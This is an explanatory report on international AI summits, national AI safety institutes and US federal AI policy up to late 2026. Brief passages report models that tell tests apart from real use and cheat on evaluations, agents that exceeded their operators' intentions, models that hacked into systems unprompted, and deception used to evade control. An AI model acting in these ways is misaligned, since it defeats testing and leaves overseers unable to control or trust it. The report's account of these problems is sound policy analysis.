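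BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The stated reason fits Britain's decision that same month to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It fits less well with Britain's signing of the New Delhi declaration a year later, since that text contains even less on national security. Perhaps a text that committed nobody to anything was easier to accept, or perhaps Britain no longer wanted to stand apart from its allies once the United States was signing too.

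### What the companies promised at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea had negotiated. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later.

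AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit, and the framework would set out:

1. how the company assesses severe risks, including before it releases a model;
2. the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless safeguards reduced it;
3. what the company would do if a model reached a threshold.

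The companies promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. As written, this goes further than anything governments promised at the four summits. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also revise their approach if they publish their reasons.

Many of the 16 companies missed the deadline. Eight days after the Paris statement, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, said that most of the 16 had fallen short of at least part of the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The count was still 12 in December, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR,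 a non-profit that tests AI models. Six of the original 16 are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

Some published frameworks leave out the central promise. METR recorded conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had written down conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

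*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The standard is severe for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so immature science can't fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about decisions as important as a pause in development, and some had weakened without clear justification, although the Seoul text had required companies to explain such changes.

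The weakening continued, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel of outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns, so their grades deserve some caution, but anyone can compare versions of a company's commitments to check whether it has removed a pause clause. Mistral AI objected that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly, because their customers choose the safety controls.

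The promise did reappear in law. Stelling and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both ask for frameworks of this kind, and SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework. Lawyers have not yet settled what would count as a violation.

### The report governments asked for

Britain also used Bletchley to commission a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, its purpose was to build a shared understanding of what the models can do and what risks they pose. An interim version came out in time for Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. By then it was called the International AI Safety Report.

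The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, but wide disagreement about the years ahead. Some experts thought a loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues reported that experts still disagreed. It again judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but it reported improvement in relevant abilities such as working autonomously, and it warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. This warning matters for the summits' main remedy, testing, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass it and still be dangerous.

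Governments seem to have made little formal use of the report at the summits. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use assessments like it to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, although a new edition had just come out before each summit. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their support for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control more loosely than the report, which gives an exact definition. Ministries may still draw on the report without citing it, which would be hard to trace.

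### Was the broader agenda a retreat?

Defenders of the later summits have a reasonable case. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so they have little to do at a meeting about testing them, but they can act on cheaper computing, skills and access to AI. The number of countries endorsing the final text rose from 28 to 58 and then to 90, including Russia, Iran and Cuba. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits as an achievement. No country has withdrawn its signature from the Bletchley Declaration, which the Paris signatories praised.

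The first two summits had already combined the subjects, which weakens this argument. The Bletchley text discusses the digital divide and help for developing countries a few paragraphs after catastrophic harm, and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. Most of those countries also signed the ministers' statement about models that deceive people and copy themselves. A wider agenda can explain the extra signatures, and a larger group may have found it harder to agree on strong wording, but neither the agenda nor the group's size required governments to drop the thresholds they had promised to propose.

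At a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that people alive today might be the last who can decide how humans and machines live together, Axios reported. He was speaking for the UN, and the speech committed no government to anything.

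## What were the AI safety institutes built to do, and why were some renamed?

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests the most advanced AI models and advises its government on their dangers. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023 and dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. By December 2026 the American body had no permanent head and about an eighth of the British one's budget. The British institute belonged to the prime minister's department and was warning about the limits of existing safety methods.

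### How a pre-release test works

AI companies test their own models, and the institutes provide a second opinion. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A test before release usually runs like this:

1. The company gives the institute access to an unreleased model. The American institute signed agreements for this with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the British one had agreements with the same two companies by early 2026.
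2. The institute's staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get past the safeguards that should stop the model from helping.
3. They report to the company, and they tell officials what the newest models can do.
4. The company repairs what it can. British testers have found serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.
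5. The company decides whether to release the model.

A company that disagrees with the findings can release the model anyway. The British and American institutes can warn ministers or publish their views, but they cannot order a delay. The biological weaknesses were an easy case because the developer agreed to fix them.

Testers also need a scale for comparing models. One British measure is the length of the hacking tasks that a model can reliably complete. Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Another measure is "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone. Testers can measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing their results.

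These results can be too low or too high. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability, so anyone reading a result should know how much computing power the testers used. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to its briefing, which is summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model can also score too high by cheating, and the American centre has published research on this. Institutes with little money are the most likely to miss a dangerous ability because they can afford less testing.

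### Who can compel a company

The European Union's AI Office is the only body in this section with legal power over developers. The others rely on developers to invite them to test models. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 inside its technology department. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require changes if a company breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

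Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and bringing skilled people into government for less than companies pay. But they point out that it cannot compel anyone to share a model, and warn that its access has been under threat.

Goodwill took time to build. In April 2024, five months after the institute opened, many developers had still not given it access to their strongest models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said companies were waiting for the British and American governments to agree on common rules and procedures. The two governments signed a partnership that month, and in November they published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

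The American arrangement is also voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts it with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a 30-day window for access to new models, but companies choose whether to take part, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would give the centre firmer powers.

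### Britain: from taskforce to security

Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce, stayed in charge.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its concerns. Many observers concluded that it would no longer work on biased algorithms or free speech. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an OECD analyst's entry in a database of national policies, describes the change as a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. Adding fraud and child abuse did broaden the remit beyond catastrophic risks,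 but dropping bias and free speech narrowed its coverage of ordinary harms.

Kyle's examples all involved a human criminal or attacker. None involved loss of control, which the institute soon had to deal with. In the September 2026 statement, Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents over the summer, including at least one that the institute itself reported. In each case the agent had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement.

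The minister's worries still follow the security list. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Narayan is most concerned about cyberattacks, then about biological and chemical danger, and then about models that exceed their instructions. Narayan thought the steps from there to human extinction were "quite significant and severe", meaning that a lot would have to go wrong, and called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

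In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brought it closer to power. In October the institute was one of the bodies behind the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which included changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

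On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham, who published the letter the next day. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Although the institute had been renamed for security, its letter gave Burnham grounds to talk about loss of control. He told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

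### The United States: three names in three years

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, became its director in February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined a consortium to support it, but Congress gave it only $10 million. When Biden asked for more, legislators proposed cuts.

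The institute remained open after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, but the administration dropped plans for its staff to attend the Paris summit. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

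The centre's task list was milder than the announcement. As NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets it out, the centre is to:

- help industry to write voluntary standards and measure the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden "backdoors" in foreign ones;
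- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" covers dangers that a tester can show today and makes it harder to justify work on dangers that researchers expect from later models. The list does not include loss of control, though it does not forbid studying it.

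The second renaming, in October 2026, changed even less. In September, Trump had ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Leong 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current tasks match those listed in June 2025 by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The US government now uses the word from the title of Bostrom's book for AI in general. Some experts think the term is more aspirational than accurate (Terrill 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

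The renamings did not change the centre's budget either, and it was still $10 million a year in November 2026. Changes in leadership disrupted the centre more, nearly a year after the first renaming. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then NIST's head has also been the centre's acting director.

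In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the White House science office and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News describes the arrangement as informal. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more attention and money. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government needs to rebuild its own expertise.

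Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST does, however, list two pieces of guidance issued under the centre's newest name, one on measuring uplift and one on handling incidents during training and testing. The missing publications therefore seem to be assessments of particular models, and perhaps mainly American ones, since the list does include an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

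### The international network and the smaller institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes, some of which did not yet exist. The network first met in San Francisco that November. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises are meant to make test results comparable across countries.

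In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The members then continued the same kind of work, publishing a list of good practices and open questions in measuring AI systems.

| Body | Where it sits in December 2026 | Start | Money or staff |
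|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | November 2023 | About $80 million a year, going by the American comparison |
| United States: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission's technology department | May 2024 | Large recruitment drive from July 2026 |
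| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | A state electronics research institute | November 2024 | Plans for 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Universities and other partners in the state's IndiaAI Mission | Announced January 2025 | Up to 200 million rupees to begin with |
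| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Australia each spend very roughly $5 million to $15 million a year on their institutes. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends about the same.

Some of these bodies are older organisations with a new role. Singapore's began in 2022 as a centre for digital trust, and the government designated it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Others have barely started. Kenya joined the network but had announced no details of its institute. Australia chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who also leads the air force's work on responsible AI, to run its institute.

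### How much of the work concerns catastrophe?

The British institute's published work gives the clearest picture of what these institutes do, and much of it concerns large-scale misuse. The institute measures AI models' hacking skill and tests safeguards against biological weapons. It also has more than £15 million for outside research and works with Britain's security agencies. Adam Beaumont, a recent interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

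The AI Security Institute compared closed models with "open-weight" ones, which anybody can download and alter. At hacking, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that holds, a company that tests its own model and blocks a dangerous ability before release protects the public for about half a year, until an open model has the same ability without a dependable block.

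Other work by the British institute has little to do with mass casualties. A study in *Science* found that training chatbots to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive on political questions, but also less accurate. Another study found that nearly one in ten people in Britain use AI for emotional purposes every week. Both subjects matter, but counting all the institute's output as work on catastrophic risk would overstate how much of that work it does.

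The American centre's output has changed more since the first renaming. Its predecessor drafted guidelines for developers and ran joint pre-release tests with Britain. Since June 2025 the centre has assessed two generations of models from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, both Chinese companies. NIST also lists an agreement to help the government evaluate AI before buying it, a paper on the statistics of testing and another on monitoring models after release. NIST says a separate initiative encourages industry to write standards for AI agents so that the agents work together and people trust them. The consortium that supports NIST's AI work now concentrates on innovation and adoption. The uplift guidance continues the old work on misuse most directly, and the centre still cooperates with the British institute, with which it ran a joint exercise in 2026.

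The newer institutes vary widely. India's plans call for research on Indian data that reflects the country's languages and cultures, and the government decided during its consultations to favour standards over regulation. Safety in these plans mostly has its everyday meaning, that a product works fairly and reliably. Japan's institute has about 23 staff, too few to repeat Britain's tests on every frontier model.

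### Retreat or protection?

Most of the evidence that the renamings were a retreat from treating AI as a catastrophic risk comes from the United States. Lutnick presented the change there as a break with regulation, and the new mandate included resisting foreign rules. Stanciuc called the renaming "more than cosmetic". Critics can also point to the centre's later troubles, but these came long after June 2025 and may instead have arisen because the White House took more interest in AI as the models grew stronger.

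The new names may instead have protected the old work. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice by MacKenzie from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Considerable evidence from the United States in 2025 supports this reading. The institute outlasted Biden's order, stayed in NIST with the same funding and kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But nobody in the administration said that protecting the work was the aim, and a government can keep an office open simply because it is useful for studying Chinese models.

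The evidence that the new name protected the institute is stronger for Britain. The security label led the institute to drop its work on bias but left its tests for dangerous abilities in place, and in 2026 ministers brought it closer to the prime minister. The label may also have had a less visible drawback, because it directs attention to attackers, and the incidents of summer 2026 involved agents that no attacker controlled.

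Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names through 2025, and Australia chose the name AI Safety Institute in November of that year, nine months after Britain had dropped it. This suggests that governments had not all lost interest in the danger, and that the word had become a liability mainly in Washington and London. But keeping the word did not make an institute focus more on catastrophic risk, as India's plans show.

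## Why did the United States adopt the framing, drop it and take part of it back?

In October 2023 President Biden required the companies that train the largest AI models to tell the federal government about their safety tests. President Trump ended that requirement on the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months later. By December 2026 Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing of AI models and a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and members of Congress were drafting bills stricter than anything Biden had ordered.

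Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so presidents used executive orders, which a successor can cancel with a signature. This caused much of the instability. The part of the framing that returned in 2026 was at first mostly the concern with cyberattacks, which Trump's officials had never abandoned.

The table shows the level of adoption for each federal step, on the five-level scale from a mention to a binding duty. It leaves out state laws, some of which already bind developers.

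| Date | Federal step | What it required of developers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies' promises to the Biden White House | Nothing by law; seven companies promised testing | Voluntary commitment |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Binding duty |
| January 2025 | Repeal of Order 14110 | Nothing | Institution |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nothing | Institution |
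| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | Nothing | Institution |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; companies may offer models for testing | Voluntary commitment |
| September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Nothing; it changes a word | No change |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Nothing by law; six companies promised controls and audits | Voluntary commitment |

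### Biden's order and its threshold

The Biden administration began by getting promises from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In July 2023 they told the White House that people inside and outside the companies would test their models before release, including for biological and cyber dangers. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

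Most of that order concerned other subjects, such as civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Biden based its requirements for developers on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

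The reports covered the company's training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run) and its tests for dangerous abilities. The order listed three such abilities: helping a novice make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The federal order therefore made loss of control something companies had to test for and report.

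This duty was binding but light, since a company had to disclose what it found and could then release the model anyway. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finished it. The threshold was also above almost every model then on the market. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was among the first models that outside researchers judged to be above it, and it came out a month after the repeal. The repeal therefore removed few reports in 2025. Its larger effect came later, because a threshold that was high in 2023 would probably cover the flagship model of every leading American developer today.

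### The repeal, and what the Action Plan kept

Republicans had promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal Biden's AI order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it, in an order reprinted in the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. More than a year later, the White House still described Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The administration objected to regulation and ideology, and hardly mentioned whether AI might help someone build a weapon.

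That helps to explain the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House science office wrote after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Most of its recommendations concern faster innovation, data centres and exports. Yet it also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national-security risks, and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Three of its proposals kept parts of the older agenda:

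- CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, would test frontier models for those risks in partnership with their developers.
- Any laboratory with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer, and the government would enforce this instead of trusting the laboratories' word.
- The government would fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because the armed forces cannot rely on software whose behaviour nobody can predict.

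The DNA rule is the firmest of these measures, but it applies to biologists and their suppliers. AI developers had no obligations to the government under the 2025 plan. Trump's officials also interpreted "control" more narrowly than Biden's had. In 2023, Biden's officials worried that a model might deceive its overseers, while the 2025 plan treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to military use.

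So the words changed a good deal in 2025, the main duty disappeared, and the testing body survived.

### The states, and the campaign to override them

California took the opposite course, and state law soon bound the leading companies more tightly than federal law did. The state's first attempt was state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group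 of experts for advice.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, covered the same subject without the heaviest duties. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so California wrote into law a danger that the Action Plan had mostly left out.

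New York took a similar path. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's before signing it that December. The law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

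Trump's officials and many Republicans in Congress wanted a single, light national rule instead. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not itself cancel a state's statute, which takes a court or an act of Congress. In the three weeks after Trump signed it, Hochul signed the RAISE Act and SB 53 came into force.

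The administration therefore needed Congress, and in March 2026 it sent lawmakers a framework for a national law. The order had promised "minimally burdensome" rules, as the consultancy EY notes, but the first big bill to follow was stricter than that. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft of more than 250 pages. According to EY, it would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, among other things. The drafters' copy is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed an order that required none of these measures.

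### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump was due to sign a stronger version of that order on 21 May, but he dropped it a few hours beforehand. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. The abandoned draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a new model, and the final order gives it 30.

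Only press reports identify the person who intervened, and nobody has published the objections in full. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is easier to interpret. Companies release major models several times a year, so a three-month review would be a serious delay, and a month is much easier to fit around a launch. BGR, in a comment by a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a workable starting point".

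The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, is short enough to go through in order.

1. Section 1 states the purpose. It credits American leadership to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then concedes that advanced AI creates new national-security concerns.
2. Section 2 is about defence. Agencies have 30 days to start hardening military and civilian networks. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure pool what they know about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are to get access to defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.
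3. Section 3(a) orders a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model".
4. Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary arrangement. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, may give the government access for up to 30 days and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.
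5. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for new models.
6. Section 4 tells prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers.

The order covers models based only on their cyber ability, so a model that could coach someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI can still test such a model under its own voluntary agreements. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen before the public launch. Officials wrote the order with attackers in mind, and it never mentions a model that acts against its developer's wishes. However, NSPM-11, a security memorandum that Trump signed three days later, calls for the AI systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable".

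The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from the "safety" of Biden's order to "security". It also notes that the order does not define a covered model or provide new funding, and that its voluntary design fails if a big developer declines to take part or if a month is too short to find the danger.

Section 3(c) is also weaker than it looks. It only stops officials from using this one section as authority to require a licence, and it leaves other laws and powers alone. By early July the administration had required Anthropic, through another route, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions the case and asks how such orders affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A company that has seen a rival forced to suspend access to its own model has a strong reason to accept a voluntary review. In the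 summer of 2026, companies therefore had no written duty to accept review, but they were under considerable pressure to do so, and no published rule set limits on that pressure.

### A testing framework that companies could not read

The government was also secretive about the arrangement. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but CBS News could report nothing about its contents in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, published on 3 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the next morning, hours before a White House briefing on the subject, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to follow the tests the government was already running. The White House had not published it by 10 September.

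There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber benchmarks secret, because a published list would help developers train for the test and help attackers learn which abilities matter. That reasoning does not apply to the rules for taking part. Semafor points out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it could not read. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model went through the process or what happened if it did badly. Voluntary commitments usually have some force because the public can compare what a company promised with what it did, but here the terms were not public.

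### One day in September: a new word and a new promise

On 29 September Trump signed two documents. One of them, Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", made "Super Intelligence" the government's new name for AI. The order attracted jokes, but it changed the law less than its title suggests. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term uses the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording.

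The order also started work on a new legal definition, with a proposal due within 60 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026). Nobody's obligations change until Congress adopts a definition, so the more likely effect is confusion. A few weeks earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. By October, the word referred both to something those two members of Congress wanted to outlaw and to something every federal agency used daily.

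The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, changed no law either but asked much more of companies. Its signatories promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. internal controls that watch a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
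2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Accounts of who signed differ. Mascellino lists executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In December the White House named the same group, but with SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which are Musk's companies. Neither list includes Microsoft or Amazon, though both had made the promises to Biden in 2023.

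The first layer makes the real change in substance. It covers models that break into systems without being told to, and it responds to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about their own tests. Trump's White House thereby officially acknowledged part of the loss-of-control problem, which the June order had left out. The outside auditor and the board committee also go further than the 2023 promises, which covered testing but included little about who inside a company would be responsible for the results. The four layers leave out the promise to halt a dangerous model that companies had made in the Seoul commitments of 2024.

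Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord itself, however, says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. IBTimes UK described its powers as unclear when Trump announced it. They became a little clearer on 15 October, when the group adopted a charter and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

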